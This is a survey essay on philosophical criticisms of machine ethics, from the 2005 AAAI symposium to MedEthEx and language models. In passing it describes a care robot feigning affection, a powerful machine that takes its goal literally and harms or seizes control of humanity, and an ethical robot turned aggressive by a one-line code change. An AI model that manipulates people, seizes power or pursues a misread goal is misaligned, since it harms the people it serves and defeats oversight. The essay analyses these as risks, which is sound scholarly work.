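# Criticisms of the machine ethics program launched at the 2005 AAAI symposium

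## What did the 2005 symposium propose to build?

Machine ethics is a research program that tries to make machines behave ethically by giving them their own ethical principles or decision procedures. The program took shape at a symposium in Arlington, Virginia, on 4–6 November 2005, chaired by the computer scientist Michael Anderson, the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and their collaborator Chris Armen. It was one of eight symposia that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held that weekend. *Robot Be Good*, a later magazine article by Anderson and Anderson, describes the meeting in its author note as the first international symposium on machine ethics.

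The Andersons had conceived the idea around the turn of the century, when most people they spoke to thought it belonged in science fiction. In 2004 they and Armen presented a first paper on it at an AAAI workshop in San Jose. For the 2005 meeting they distinguished machine ethics from computer ethics, which deals with how people use computers and covers issues such as hacking, software ownership and invasions of privacy. A few writers had also asked how people ought to treat machines. The organisers pointed out that in all of this work only humans did any ethical reasoning. Machine ethics would study how machines behave towards their users and other machines, and would try to make some machines do part of that reasoning.

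Anderson and Anderson's *Machine Ethics* (Cambridge University Press, 2011), a volume of essays, illustrates the difference by comparing an ordinary vacuum cleaner, which a person steers, with a Roomba, which moves around the room by itself. Ethics for the ordinary vacuum cleaner applies to the person steering it, but nobody steers the Roomba, so any consideration for what lies in its path has to come from the machine or its designer.

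AAAI (2005) lists 19 papers and a preface in the proceedings. Several describe programs or designs for programs. Others are philosophical papers on Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, the ambiguous status of autonomous robots, and artifacts as carriers of morality. In two papers that stood somewhat apart from the rest, Steve Torrance asked about human rights for robots and David Calverley about the legal status of a nonbiological machine. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) observes that neither seems to have argued that these topics belonged to the new field. The Andersons' later writings explicitly excluded humans' treatment of machines from it.

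### Three reasons for the field

In 2007, the Andersons gave three reasons for taking up the project. The most obvious was that machines could hurt people unless somebody built in a safeguard. South Korea had enlisted more than 30 companies and 1,000 scientists to put a robot in every home by 2010, a driverless vehicle had crossed 132 miles of desert, and the United States Army was developing armed robots.

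A machine can do harm without doing anything dramatic. In the 2011 volume, the Andersons describe a demonstration video of a small mobile robot that does little more than set and give reminders. It asks a woman whether she has taken her medication, has her show it the empty pillbox, and lectures her on the importance of the drug. A relative watches over the internet, and the video gives no hint that she knows. Later the robot announces her favourite television show while she has guests. When she tells it to go away, it answers, "You don't love me anymore". The Andersons saw paternalism, a probable breach of privacy and a false suggestion of affection in a machine that its makers presumably regarded as a mobile alarm clock.

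The second reason was public acceptance. The computer scientist Bill Joy had argued in 2000 that humanity should give up some dangerous technologies. The Andersons thought that people feared autonomous machines largely because they doubted the machines would behave well, and that research on machine ethics was a more realistic answer than giving up the technology. This reason is weaker than the first, because people can come to trust a machine that isn't trustworthy.

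Their third reason was the benefit to philosophy. A philosopher who wants a theory to run on a computer has to say exactly what it requires, and may find faults in it while doing so. The Andersons liked to quote Daniel Dennett's remark that AI "makes philosophy honest". They suggested starting with medical ethics, where doctors and hospital ethics boards had argued over real cases for years and had begun to agree on many of them.

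Other early supporters made an engineering argument. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) pointed out in *Why Machine Ethics?* that hundreds of people, often in separate companies, contribute to a complex machine, so no single person can fully grasp how it will respond to new inputs. The designers' good intentions are therefore not enough. They gave the example of Colin Allen's drive from Texas to California, when the credit card company's computer flagged a purchase almost 2,000 miles from home as suspicious and refused his card at a petrol station near the Pacific. A phone call to a human agent settled the matter, but Allen and the others asked how people would feel if an automated medical system refused a relative a life-saving operation.

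### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

Most of the debate uses the philosopher James Moor's vocabulary. Moor distinguished four senses in which one might call a machine an ethical agent, from weakest to strongest.

An *ethical impact agent* is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (Philosophy Now), Moor gives the example of a digital watch that encourages its owner to be on time for appointments. A more serious example is the robot jockey that rides camels in races in Qatar, where it has replaced enslaved young boys.

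An *implicit ethical agent* is a machine whose designer has constrained it to behave well, without representing any ethical principle inside it. Cash machines and aircraft autopilots are examples. Programmers design a cash machine so that it doesn't cheat the bank or the customer, but the machine has no representation of cheating.

An *explicit ethical agent* represents ethical principles and uses them to work out what to do. Moor compared it to a chess program, which represents the position on the board, identifies the legal moves and assesses them by how well they serve the aim of checkmate. An explicit ethical agent would represent a situation, identify the possible actions and assess them by some ethical theory. No household owned such a machine in 2005, and the nearest thing to one was a prototype like MedEthEx, an advisor on medical dilemmas that the Andersons and Armen published the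 following year.

A *full ethical agent* has the features usually attributed to adult humans, such as consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity to have thoughts and aims that are about something).

Moor did not settle whether a machine would need the real features or could just behave as if it had them. The classification he presented at the symposium had a further class, which he dropped in print. The Andersons guessed that he dropped it because of the dispute over whether a machine developed by humans can be truly autonomous. In the published version, Moor named the explicit ethical agent as the current research challenge, and most people in the field agreed. An argument that machines will never be conscious therefore doesn't show that the program's goal is out of reach, unless it also assumes that only a full ethical agent can make ethical decisions.

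### Why implicit agents were not enough

Hardly anyone objects to implicit ethical agents, which Moor regarded as a matter of good software engineering. Explicit ethical agents are much harder to build, and many people find them more alarming, so the Andersons had to explain why anyone should want them.

The Andersons thought Moor had drawn the right distinction but missed what was most important about it, which was justification. An explicit agent can justify an act by citing the principle it used to choose it, whereas a machine that merely produces correct judgments has no such principle to cite. They compared this with Kant's distinction between a person who acts from duty and one who only happens to act in accordance with it. They also held that because people will question what autonomous machines do to them, they need transparency to accept the answer, and that a principle provides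 it if it is in understandable language and seems reasonable to them.

The Andersons also argued that a principle still applies in situations designers did not foresee, while a list of separate instructions does not. A designer can list nearly everything a cash machine might do and attach a safeguard to each item. But a robot that looks after an old person has to weigh several ethically significant factors, and its designers will not have anticipated every situation it faces.

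Both arguments rest on assumptions that were easy to accept at the time. A principle justifies an act only if the machine derived the act from it. A program that computes its choice from a written rule automatically meets that condition. But a principle helps in a new case only if it holds in that case, and no way of building the program guarantees that it will. The Andersons' own volume also contains a milder doubt that a neural network that learns to judge cases may fall somewhere between implicit and explicit, in which case a machine might not have to be explicit to count as ethical.

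They also considered whether a machine might start out behaving well and later become selfish. They drew on the philosopher Eric Dietrich, who had argued that evolution may have disposed humans to behave badly because doing so helped them compete. Machines don't have this evolutionary history, which removes one source of selfishness, but they might still become selfish in some other way.

### The approaches on show

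The participants agreed far more on the goal than on how to reach it. The Utilibot project outlined a mobile robot that would follow utilitarian principles. The Andersons and Armen showed a program that added up the pleasure and displeasure each action would cause and chose the action with the best total. They also presented a system built on prima facie duties, the philosopher W. D. Ross's term for obligations that hold unless a stronger one overrides them. Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello proposed to have robots use deontic logic, a formal logic of obligation and permission, to prove that their actions were permissible. Bruce McLaren drew lessons from two programs that reason about ethical problems using past cases. Marcello Guarini trained a neural network on moral judgments, and Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki wanted to derive common-sense morality from statistics on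 web text.

Wendell Wallach, Colin Allen and Iva Smit gave the symposium a way to sort these efforts. A *top-down* approach starts from a stated moral theory, such as utilitarianism, Kant's categorical imperative (roughly, act only on rules that you could will everyone to follow) or Asimov's laws, and derives decisions from it. Allen, who trained as a philosopher of science and mind, not as an ethicist, told the Austrian Ministry of Defence (2010) in an interview that this line of work began with the technical question of whether anyone could actually compute a theory such as Kant's or Bentham's.

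A *bottom-up* approach starts from cases or experience. The builders set a goal or a standard of performance, which they need not express in terms of any theory, and let the system develop a way to meet it. Allen and colleagues mention learning algorithms and genetic algorithms, which generate many variants of a program and keep the more successful ones. The approach is attractive because nobody has to decide first which moral theory is true. Its drawback is that the finished system may contain nothing a person could read as a principle.

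The Andersons' own work shows why the distinction between top-down and bottom-up methods should be kept separate from the distinction between explicit and implicit ethics. They took a list of duties from Ross, top-down. Ross had not said which duty takes priority when duties conflict, so they proposed to learn that rule bottom-up, by generalising from intuitions about the right answer in particular cases. The resulting rule was still explicit, and the machine could cite it.

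All this produced little running software. In *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, published in Philosophy Now, Wallach described the field as mostly philosophical reflections with a few experiments.

### Doubts at the symposium, and what came after

Some doubts about the program came from its own participants. In *A Robust View of Machine Ethics*, Torrance described the position that only sentient organisms can be moral agents, but left open whether it is true. The proceedings also include "Machine Ethics and Human Ethics: A Critical View", which is a criticism judging by its title, though the title doesn't indicate which objection it made. Bill Hibbard, who was peripheral to the meeting, complained in *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics* that nearly all the implementations relied on logic.

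Moor, a supporter, expected explicit ethical agents to be extremely difficult to build, because people don't understand ethics or learning well enough and computers lack common sense and knowledge of the world. McLaren had built programs that reason about ethics but did not want machines to make ethical decisions themselves. The 2011 volume includes his disagreement with the Andersons over this. Allen and his co-authors acknowledged that research might reveal clear limits to artificial moral agents, their term for machines that reason about moral questions and act on the result without a human deciding each case. They wrote that engineers should then stop relying on autonomous systems and bring more human intervention into the machines' decisions.

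The Andersons also qualified their own proposal, more than some of their critics have noticed. Susan Leigh Anderson recommended starting with programs that only advise people, because a machine that acts on moral principles has to determine whether to include itself among those whose interests it weighs, and an advisor does not. She did not ask for a complete moral theory either, since machines work in limited domains and the theory needs answers only for those. She and Michael Anderson thought it unwise to let machines act alone where ethicists disagree about correct behaviour. They did insist on consistency, which they thought a machine could achieve better than a person carried away by emotion. These limits make the program easier to defend, but they also require its supporters to determine where ethicists disagree little enough for machines to act alone.

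The symposium led to a special issue of *IEEE Intelligent Systems* in July/August 2006, in which Moor published the lasting version of the classification and Allen, Wallach and Smit argued for the field. The Cambridge volume followed in 2011. Its editors devoted one part of the book to problems with the program, with essays by Drew McDermott, Torrance, Blay Whitby, Deborah Johnson, Luciano Floridi and others, and presented these problems as issues the field had to resolve to progress.

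Critics make four recurring objections. Some deny that a machine can be a moral agent, or hold that nobody should try to build one. Others doubt that any moral theory can be turned into a working program. A third objection is that, even if one could, nobody has the standing to choose the theory for everyone else. The fourth is that principles written by a programmer may not control a learned system, one whose behaviour comes mainly from training on data or rewards.

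## Can a machine be a moral agent, and should anyone try to build one?

The philosopher Deborah Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), argued that computers matter morally but can never be moral agents by themselves. She began with an account of action that she thought almost all moral theories presuppose. It sets five conditions:

1. The agent has internal mental states, such as beliefs and desires, and one of them is an intending to act.
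2. The agent does something outwardly, for example by moving its body.
3. The internal states cause the outward event.
4. The outward event has an effect in the world.
5. The effect falls on a *patient*, meaning someone whom an action can harm or help.

Johnson granted that computers can meet the last four conditions. A change inside a computer can cause it to send a signal that turns off a life support machine, which can harm the person attached to it. She thought computers fail the first condition because they have no mental states. Even if someone stretched the word "mental" to cover their internal states, she argued, none of those states would be an intending to act.

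Johnson gave the example of two men, John and Jack, who have the same beliefs and desires about a woman named Mary. John picks up a gun and shoots her. Jack also has a gun at hand but doesn't shoot her. Only John formed an "intending to act", and Johnson thought he did so freely. She held that without that freedom there is behaviour but no action, and moral responsibility makes no sense.

Supporters of machine agency could suggest that neural networks, too, are free in some sense, because they learn to behave in ways their programmers cannot predict. Johnson answered that nobody can know whether a computer's unpredictability resembles human freedom in the way that matters morally. But that answer leaves the possibility open, so it doesn't support her conclusion that computers can *never* be moral agents. Compatibilists would also dispute her account of freedom, since they hold that people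 can be free even if prior causes fully determine what they do.

Johnson wanted moral evaluation to cover a machine's designer, its users and the machine itself as a group. She described a landmine that kills a child many years after a battle. Neither the designer nor the soldiers who laid the mine intended to kill that child, and nobody is operating it any more. Johnson still traced the death to the designer, the soldiers and the mine, which the designer had made to explode under pressure. She said the same of a program that breaks into computers and learns better techniques as it goes, until its designer and user no longer know how it works. Their ignorance doesn't excuse them, because they took a risk by releasing something they didn't fully understand.

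### Does a moral agent need feelings?

Other critics thought that a moral agent must be able to feel. Torrance offered a biological argument for this view, though he left the question open. Living things sustain themselves by exchanging material with their surroundings and maintaining a boundary, which arguably gives them purposes of their own, whereas a machine has only the purposes its makers gave it. On this view, a being can owe moral duties only if it also has interests that others should respect, so an artificial organism might qualify as a moral agent but a computer could not.

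Torrance recognized a difficulty with this position. The owners of a ski resort might let a program decide each day whether a slope is safe to open, and people might well hold the program accountable in some sense, although it has no interests. A second difficulty is that single-celled organisms also maintain themselves, so self-maintenance is at most one part of moral agency, and the argument needs a further reason why nothing else could take its place.

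In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) made the argument without relying on biology. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature physically identical to a person but without conscious experience. A *moral* zombie would donate to charity or injure people exactly as humans do, but would feel nothing. Véliz argued that it could not be a moral agent, because understanding what it means to hurt someone requires knowing what pain is like, and a being that feels nothing can't value anything, even if it has a list of "values" with numbers attached.

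She concluded that Moor's explicit and full ethical agents are one category. If she is right, the program cannot reach its goal with insentient machines. Her conclusion requires two separate claims. The first is that an insentient machine can't deserve praise or blame, which is plausible. The second concerns performance, and holds that such a machine can't recognise ethical problems and respond to them adequately. She supports the second claim mainly by arguing that morality does not reduce to rules. A program instructed not to make people cry would go wrong when a child needs a vaccination. This is a fair criticism of simple rules, but it applies equally to a sentient being that follows them rigidly.

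Véliz also wrote that people can't persuade an algorithm with good reasons and can only reprogram it. That described most software reasonably well in 2021, but people now often get a language model to change its answer by arguing with it. Véliz could reply that the model still doesn't *care* about the reasons, but that difference is now harder to see in behaviour.

### Two replies from supporters of machine agency

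Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders had proposed in 2004 a definition of agency that leaves out minds. They held that whether something is an agent depends on the level of abstraction, the set of features an observer chooses to consider. At a given level, something is an agent if it is interactive (it and its surroundings affect each other), autonomous (it can change its state without directly responding to something outside) and adaptable (its interactions can change the rules by which it operates). It is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. Floridi and Sanders called this "mind-less morality". Such an agent is accountable, in their sense, when it is the source of the good or evil, but it is responsible only if it also has the right intentional states.

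Véliz objected that a tornado also operates without human help. That counts against autonomy as a sufficient test, but Floridi and Sanders also required adaptability, and a tornado doesn't learn. Her better objection is that identifying someone as a moral agent already means treating them as a fit target of praise or blame, so accountability without responsibility has little value. Johnson objected to the choice of level of abstraction. A description that leaves out the people who designed and use a machine may suit an engineer, but those people matter when someone asks who did wrong. Floridi and Sanders showed that "moral agent" can have a useful technical meaning, but not that anything with this technical status can be blamed.

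In 2007 the Andersons argued instead that the objection confuses performing and justifying the right action with being morally responsible for it. In their view, responsibility requires intentionality and free will, but to do the right thing a machine only has to act correctly and be able to cite an acceptable principle that it is following. They were more cautious about emotions, since a moral agent has to take suffering into account, but they thought a machine might do this without suffering itself.

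In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), machine ethicists and commentators gave separate answers to their critics. The Andersons went further in theirs, saying that their machines lack the qualities needed for responsibility, that this is a good thing, and that the blame for unethical behaviour should go to the designers and builders.

This concedes the objection and narrows the program's claim. The Andersons and Johnson now agree almost entirely on who deserves the blame. The concession makes little practical difference to the program, because a hospital that wants a robot to treat patients well does not need the robot to be blameworthy. Fabio Fossa, another contributor to Poulsen and colleagues, thought that Johnson and several other critics had only ever opposed the idea of machines as full, responsible agents, and would not object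 to tools that operate within moral constraints.

But the Andersons do have to give up part of their comparison between an explicit ethical agent and Kant's person who acts from duty. Kant praised that person as someone responsible for the choice, and a machine that merely derives its output from a rule and prints the rule deserves no such praise. The printout may still be very useful to the people who have to check the machine. The Andersons' view also places a heavy burden on designers, who take the blame for decisions in situations they could not foresee, according to the Andersons' own argument for using principles. Johnson's point about risk is the natural defence of this arrangement.

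### Keshet on language models

Language models write fluent moral arguments, which makes them a harder case than the programs Johnson had in mind. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argued that they are still not fit subjects of moral responsibility. A responsible agent must be able to answer for what it did, by justifying or repudiating it. To do that, it must have thoughts that mean something to it, and it must regard its actions as its own. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only for the people who read it. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is malfunctioning, but it hasn't made a mistake in the way a person does.

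A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. It can therefore give different answers to the same question, which might look like choice. Keshet replied that randomness makes an output unpredictable but doesn't make anyone its author. The argument extends to reasoning models, which may produce several candidate solutions and select the most frequent or consistent one. Keshet regarded this as selection by score, in which the model doesn't recognize the candidates as competing reasons.

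Keshet's standard improves on Johnson's in one respect. It requires only that an agent act for reasons and own what it does, not that its actions be undetermined, so a compatibilist can accept it. The evidence that language models fail this standard is weaker. Keshet relies largely on a description of how the models work, but a description of the brain as cells passing signals would also leave out commitment. To get from that description to the conclusion, Keshet draws on older arguments by the philosopher John Searle and the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad that manipulating symbols does not by itself produce understanding or meaning. Functionalists, who think mental states consist in their causal roles, reject those arguments. Keshet also describes training as learning to predict the next token, though developers now add a good deal of training that rewards whole answers.

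One of Keshet's examples is a model that defends keeping promises in one conversation and breaking them in another, and cannot reconcile the two. But people also contradict themselves, and a model shown both answers can at least revise one. It is much harder to establish whether the model is then committed to the revision. Keshet's practical conclusion, that responsibility stays with the designers, deployers, users and institutions, doesn't depend on settling that question. Johnson had reached nearly the same conclusion 20 years earlier.

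### The reasons for building moral machines

Even if machines cannot be responsible, people might still want machines that reason about morality. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, argued that nobody had given a good reason to build them. They counted six reasons in the literature. They also discussed the growing complexity of robots under a separate heading, though it fits best with the prevention of harm.

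Supporters said that moral machines were inevitable because robots were entering hospitals, homes and armies and would need moral reasoning there. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answered that a machine can be in a morally charged situation without having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home is trained to be safe with the residents, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Their main example was Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls and uses the caller's breathing and speech patterns to estimate the risk of a heart attack. Lives depend on it, but the human operator makes the decision.

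Fossa replied in the paper by Poulsen and colleagues that Corti isn't autonomous, so it can't show that autonomous machines can do without moral reasoning. If somebody automated the whole emergency service, the moral part of the operator's job would pass to the machine. This is right, but somebody would first have to decide to automate the service. The roboticist Alan Winfield, who has built simple ethical robots, agreed with the critics that explicit ethical agents are not inevitable.

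**Preventing harm.** Van Wynsberghe and Robbins wanted engineers to build safe robots and to stop calling them moral. They saw no reason to treat robots differently from lawn mowers, which have guards, or lifts, which have door sensors. If a machine is too complex to predict, its owners can restrict where it operates. For example, nobody can predict AlphaGo's next move, but this is harmless because the program only plays Go.

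Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines* (2020), called this a false dichotomy and described three kinds of case in which safety is not enough:

- A machine could allow harm by doing nothing, as when someone falls into a river.
- It may have to weigh one person's safety against another's, as a driverless car might in an unavoidable crash.
- Safety may conflict with another value, as when a patient refuses medicine.

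The crash is a less convincing example than it seems. Alejandro Rosas, another contributor to the paper by Poulsen and colleagues, thought that cars should handle such dilemmas as the law requires, which would make them implicit ethical agents. The patient is a better example, because a robot that gets the medicine into her every time is treating her badly even if it is perfectly safe.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins asked whether the public was meant to trust the algorithm, the designer or the development process, and pointed out that each would require openness about how the machine works. They also found it inconsistent to call robots unpredictable and then ask people to trust them. The Andersons answered that a machine earns trust by giving the principle behind its action. Winfield doubted that ethical behaviour would increase trust, and Formosa and Ryan thought it could either increase or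 reduce it. An ordinary bomb is easier to predict than an autonomous weapon that may hold back if it detects a child.

One argument for building moral machines is that they could prevent immoral use, for example by refusing to help a burglar. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins objected that nobody can say in advance which uses are wrong, citing cases such as a car that won't start for a drunk driver and so might trap a woman trying to escape a violent partner. This example partly undermines their position, because the car follows a fixed safety rule of the kind they recommend and cannot take her situation into account. Erica Neely, who defended machine ethics in Poulsen and colleagues, still thought preventing misuse was a bad reason to build moral machines, since people can misuse almost any object.

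**Better moral reasoning.** Supporters hoped that machines, which don't get tired or angry, would reason better than people. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins replied that "better" assumes a known moral standard, that good judgement may require emotions, and that people who hand over moral decisions may lose the skill of making them. Rosas thought the demand for a standard went too far, because few people regard human rights as a fiction. Winfield again sided with the critics. After putting a simple robot in a balanced ethical dilemma, he concluded that the idea of robots resolving dilemmas better than humans is a fallacy.

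**Understanding morality.** Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argued that emotion, circumstances and evolution shape how people actually reason about right and wrong, so programming an ethical theory teaches little about human morality. This objection does not address part of what the Andersons hoped to do, which was to find faults in the theories themselves. Understanding morality is also the reason for building moral machines that best fits what the contributors to Poulsen and colleagues agreed on. They all thought the research worthwhile, though they disagreed about nearly everything else, including whether anyone should use such machines outside a laboratory.

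Van Wynsberghe and Robbins called for a moratorium on selling robots claimed to have ethical reasoning skills, while academics continued to study the issues. Winfield called this premature in 2019, since the only explicit ethical agents were a few laboratory prototypes.

### Provable safety and the risks of success

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy had already rejected machine ethics in favour of safety, but he asked for much more than guards and sensors. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering* (2013) he called attempts to let machines make ethical decisions misguided, and challenged researchers to develop systems that can prove they are safe, even while they improve themselves. Such a proof would give more assurance than a good record on test cases. But it has to start from a definition of "safe", and for a machine that looks after people, whoever writes that definition would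 have to answer moral questions about what counts as harm and whose safety comes first.

Stephen Cave and colleagues, in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (2019), saw good initial reasons to pursue the field but listed four risks. An ethical machine might fail or turn into an unethical one. It might marginalise other value systems. Its builders might create a being that can be wronged. And people who rely on it might lose some of their moral agency.

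Experimental evidence supports the first risk. Winfield reported in Poulsen and colleagues that he and Dieter Vanderelst had made an ethical robot competitive or aggressive by changing less than one line of code. The robot's ethical rules took up only a few lines, so an attacker would know exactly what to change. This is an unwelcome side effect of making principles easy for people to find and read, as the Andersons wanted.

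### Chatbots that already answer moral questions

People now ask commercial chatbots moral questions. A chatbot that gives advice seems similar to Corti, because a person makes the final decision. But when a chatbot refuses a request, such as one for help tracking a former partner's phone, usually no one reviews the decision, so companies have given it a moral role at least in refusals.

The "safe, not moral" argument fails for general-purpose chatbots because they aren't confined to a restricted context. If someone asks one whether to stop a parent's treatment, bad moral advice is itself the danger. The rejection of the argument from immoral use also fails for these systems. The hard cases show that it is difficult to decide what a chatbot should refuse, but a company that offers one has to decide, because answering every request is also a policy.

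The doubts about trust hold up much better. Widespread use shows that people accept chatbots, which doesn't make them acceptable, and van Wynsberghe and Robbins were right to draw that distinction. The Andersons' remedy is hard to apply to chatbots because nobody can easily check whether a learned system derived its answer from the principle it cites.

Their doubts about better reasoning hold where people disagree about the right answer, but are weaker where nearly everyone agrees. The worry about lost skills has become more serious. Formosa and Ryan thought it would matter only if moral machines became widespread and people handed much of their moral work to them, and popular chatbots have brought the first condition much closer. Researchers can pursue a better understanding of morality in a laboratory, so that goal is not a reason to sell moral machines.

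Van Wynsberghe and Robbins were also right that these products were not inevitable, since companies chose to release them. A moratorium, which Winfield considered premature in 2019, would now have to deal with products that people already use.

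## Can a moral theory be turned into a program, and whose theory would it be?

The simplest moral theory to program is act utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one likely to produce the greatest net good for everyone it affects. The Andersons took the version that counts only pleasure and displeasure, and reduced it to one formula:

Total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability)

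Intensity might run from −2 for strong displeasure to 2 for strong pleasure, and duration might be in days. Probability is the chance that the person will feel that pleasure or displeasure. For each possible action, the program multiplies the three numbers for every person affected and adds up the results (Σ). It then picks the action with the highest total.

Suppose a robot controls the television in a home for six people. Five of them want to watch films past midnight for a week. The sixth sleeps next to the lounge and would get hardly any rest.

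| | Leave it on | Turn it off at ten |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the five viewers | 1 × 7 × 0.9 = 6.3 | 0 |
| The sixth resident | −2 × 7 × 1 = −14 | 1 × 7 × 1 = 7 |
| Total | 31.5 − 14 = 17.5 | 7 |

The robot leaves the television on. The total does not reflect that one person bore all the displeasure. The scale makes this worse because it stops at −2, so even agony for the sixth resident would count for no more than the mild pleasure of two other people over the same period.

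The Andersons thought a machine might follow this theory better than people do, since people estimate instead of calculating, favour themselves and their friends, and overlook some of their options. They treated getting the numbers as a separate problem, which a human utilitarian also faces. That is fair, but most of the moral difficulty is in choosing the numbers, since somebody has to decide how a lost night's sleep compares with a good film. The Andersons also accepted that following the theory can violate people's rights, and that it ignores what people deserve, which depends on the past.

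### What happens when a machine follows the formula

In *There is no ‘I’ in ‘Robot’*, the philosopher Christopher Grau (2010) asked whether anyone should build a utilitarian robot. He drew on the 2004 film *I, Robot*, in which a central computer seizes power to save humanity from itself. Grau considered two standard objections to utilitarianism and concluded that only one of them applies to robots.

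The first objection comes from Bernard Williams, who imagined a man who can save either his wife or a stranger. If the man has to work out that morality permits him to save his wife, he has had "one thought too many". Williams thought that utilitarianism cuts people off from the attachments that make their lives their own. Grau replied that designers can build a robot without such attachments, and perhaps should, because it might be wrong to give a robot a life of its own and then require it to set that life aside.

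The second objection comes from John Rawls. A person can sensibly accept pain today for pleasure tomorrow, but utilitarianism applies the same reasoning to a whole society, as if everyone in it were one person. The sixth resident gets nothing from the other five's enjoyment. This objection concerns the people the robot affects, so changing the robot's psychology cannot remove it. Grau concluded that robots should not treat humans along utilitarian lines, and that a utilitarian machine would also be a bad adviser to humans whose acts affect other people. That counts against the Andersons' idea of a utilitarian adviser, even though an adviser leaves the final decision to a person.

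Rawls's objection applies equally to a human doctor who kills one patient to give his organs to five others, and Grau agreed that it makes no difference who violates the patient's rights. But a human utilitarian usually has other scruples that a program containing only the formula lacks. Its designers could add rights that it may never violate, but the program would then implement a different theory.

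The problem gets much worse if the machine is very powerful. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) asked readers to imagine an unstoppable genie that will enforce whatever moral principles they give it, exactly as stated, throughout the universe. If they tell it to maximise pleasure, it might fill the universe with tiny digital minds that repeat one pleasant experience forever. If they tell it to minimise human suffering, it could painlessly kill everyone. If they tell it to satisfy people's desires, it might rewire everyone to want only to lie on the ground, because that could be easier than satisfying desires that are inconsistent and conflict with one another.

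Muehlhauser and Helm thought a sufficiently capable machine would, like this genie, have great power and take its goal literally. Many people now doubt that it would take its goal literally, because language models usually grasp what someone means by a loosely worded request. But understanding the request doesn't remove the danger if the machine's actual goal is something else. The argument also depends on the machine searching for its own options. The television robot has only two, and neither is monstrous, but a machine that can consider millions of actions is more likely to find one that scores well for a reason nobody thought of.

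People who hold a crude moral theory do less damage than a powerful machine would, because their power is limited and other people can stop them. The argument therefore counts more against powerful machines than against people. It doesn't count against every kind of machine ethics, and Muehlhauser and Helm themselves recommended further work on theories based on what people would want under ideal conditions.

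### MedEthEx

For their own system, the Andersons preferred several prima facie duties to a single value. With Armen, they built MedEthEx, the medical adviser, around one type of dilemma. When a competent adult patient refuses a treatment that a health-care worker has recommended, the worker must decide whether to try again to change the patient's mind or accept the refusal.

The program considers three duties, which the Andersons took from a standard list in medical ethics: respect for the patient's autonomy, nonmaleficence (not harming the patient) and beneficence (promoting the patient's welfare). It works as follows:

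1. The user answers questions about the case.
2. The program converts the answers into a score for each duty under each action, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction.
3. It subtracts the scores of one action from those of the other.
4. It checks the differences against a learned principle, which consists of minimum values that they have to reach.
5. It displays the recommended action and the reason for it.

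The program learned the principle by inductive logic programming, which searches for a logical rule that fits a set of examples. It began with the most general rule possible, that every action is preferable to every other, and narrowed it until it fitted the examples. These duties and scores allowed only 18 cases. The Andersons and Armen gave the program the right answers to four of them, and used the same four with the actions swapped as examples of wrong answers. The resulting principle gave the correct answer in the other 14.

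The principle is that a health-care worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either violate nonmaleficence to any degree or severely violate beneficence. A decision is fully autonomous if it is intentional, based on sufficient understanding, and sufficiently free of both outside pressures, such as a lack of money, and inner ones, such as pain or irrational fear.

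Suppose a patient refuses an antibiotic that would probably save her life, because she has an irrational fear of the drug. The scores might look like this:

| Duty | Try again | Accept | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| Nonmaleficence | +2 | −2 | +4 |
| Beneficence | +2 | −2 | +4 |

The program recommends trying again because the refusal isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would let her come to serious harm. If she had refused because of a settled religious conviction, accepting would score +2 for autonomy and the difference would be −3. The principle would then favour accepting her decision, even though the other two rows would stay the same.

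The program produced a general rule that it could cite, which is what the Andersons wanted from an explicit agent. They believed nobody had stated this rule before. The program also supplied the priority rule missing from Ross's list, at least for this dilemma.

But the program leaves most of the moral judgment to its user. In the antibiotic case, the user must first do the hard part, which is recognising that the patient's fear is irrational and that her refusal is therefore not fully autonomous. Only then can the program compare anything. With only 18 possible cases, someone could also have listed the answers in a table. The principle is shorter than the table and easier to discuss, but success on the other 14 cases is weak evidence that the method would work in a larger domain.

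The standard for judging the machine's answers was also weak. The Andersons took the right answers from a discussion of similar cases in a book by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and wrote that they had assumed bioethicists agreed with those answers. They planned a stricter test, in which an evaluator would compare the machine's decisions and reasons with those of a trained ethicist.

They did use the principle in a second program, EthEl, which reminds patients to take their medicine and determines when to notify an overseer that a patient has refused. A doctor enters how much harm a missed dose could do, how much good the medicine could do, and how many hours each effect would take. As time passes, the program adjusts the duty scores until the principle favours a reminder or a notification. Unlike an adviser, EthEl acts on the result itself. But people had to notice that the two dilemmas were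 alike and match notifying the overseer with trying again.

### Do the limits apply to people too?

Outside such small domains, a machine needs common sense. *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics* (Moor, 2006) listed computers' lack of it among the obstacles to building explicit ethical agents. Current language models have reduced that obstacle. They can usually explain why refusing a drug out of panic differs from refusing it on principle, a distinction MedEthEx left entirely to its user.

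Moor also counts the lack of a unified ethical theory as an obstacle. People lack one too, but they can act without it. A good nurse may never have decided between Kant and Bentham. An explicit ethical agent needs a stated principle before it can decide anything, so the obstacle is more serious for machines, though less so in the narrow domains the Andersons chose.

In *Limitations and risks of machine ethics*, Brundage (2014) argued that machine ethics can make good behaviour more likely in some situations but can't guarantee it, because of the nature of ethics, the limited computing power of any agent and the complexity of the world. These limits apply to people too, and we don't expect doctors to guarantee good behaviour. But a guarantee matters more for a machine installed in a million homes, since one mistake in its principles can occur in all of them. Brundage also argued that even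 a complete technical solution would not ensure good results for society. For example, perfectly considerate care robots could still leave old people lonelier if families stopped visiting.

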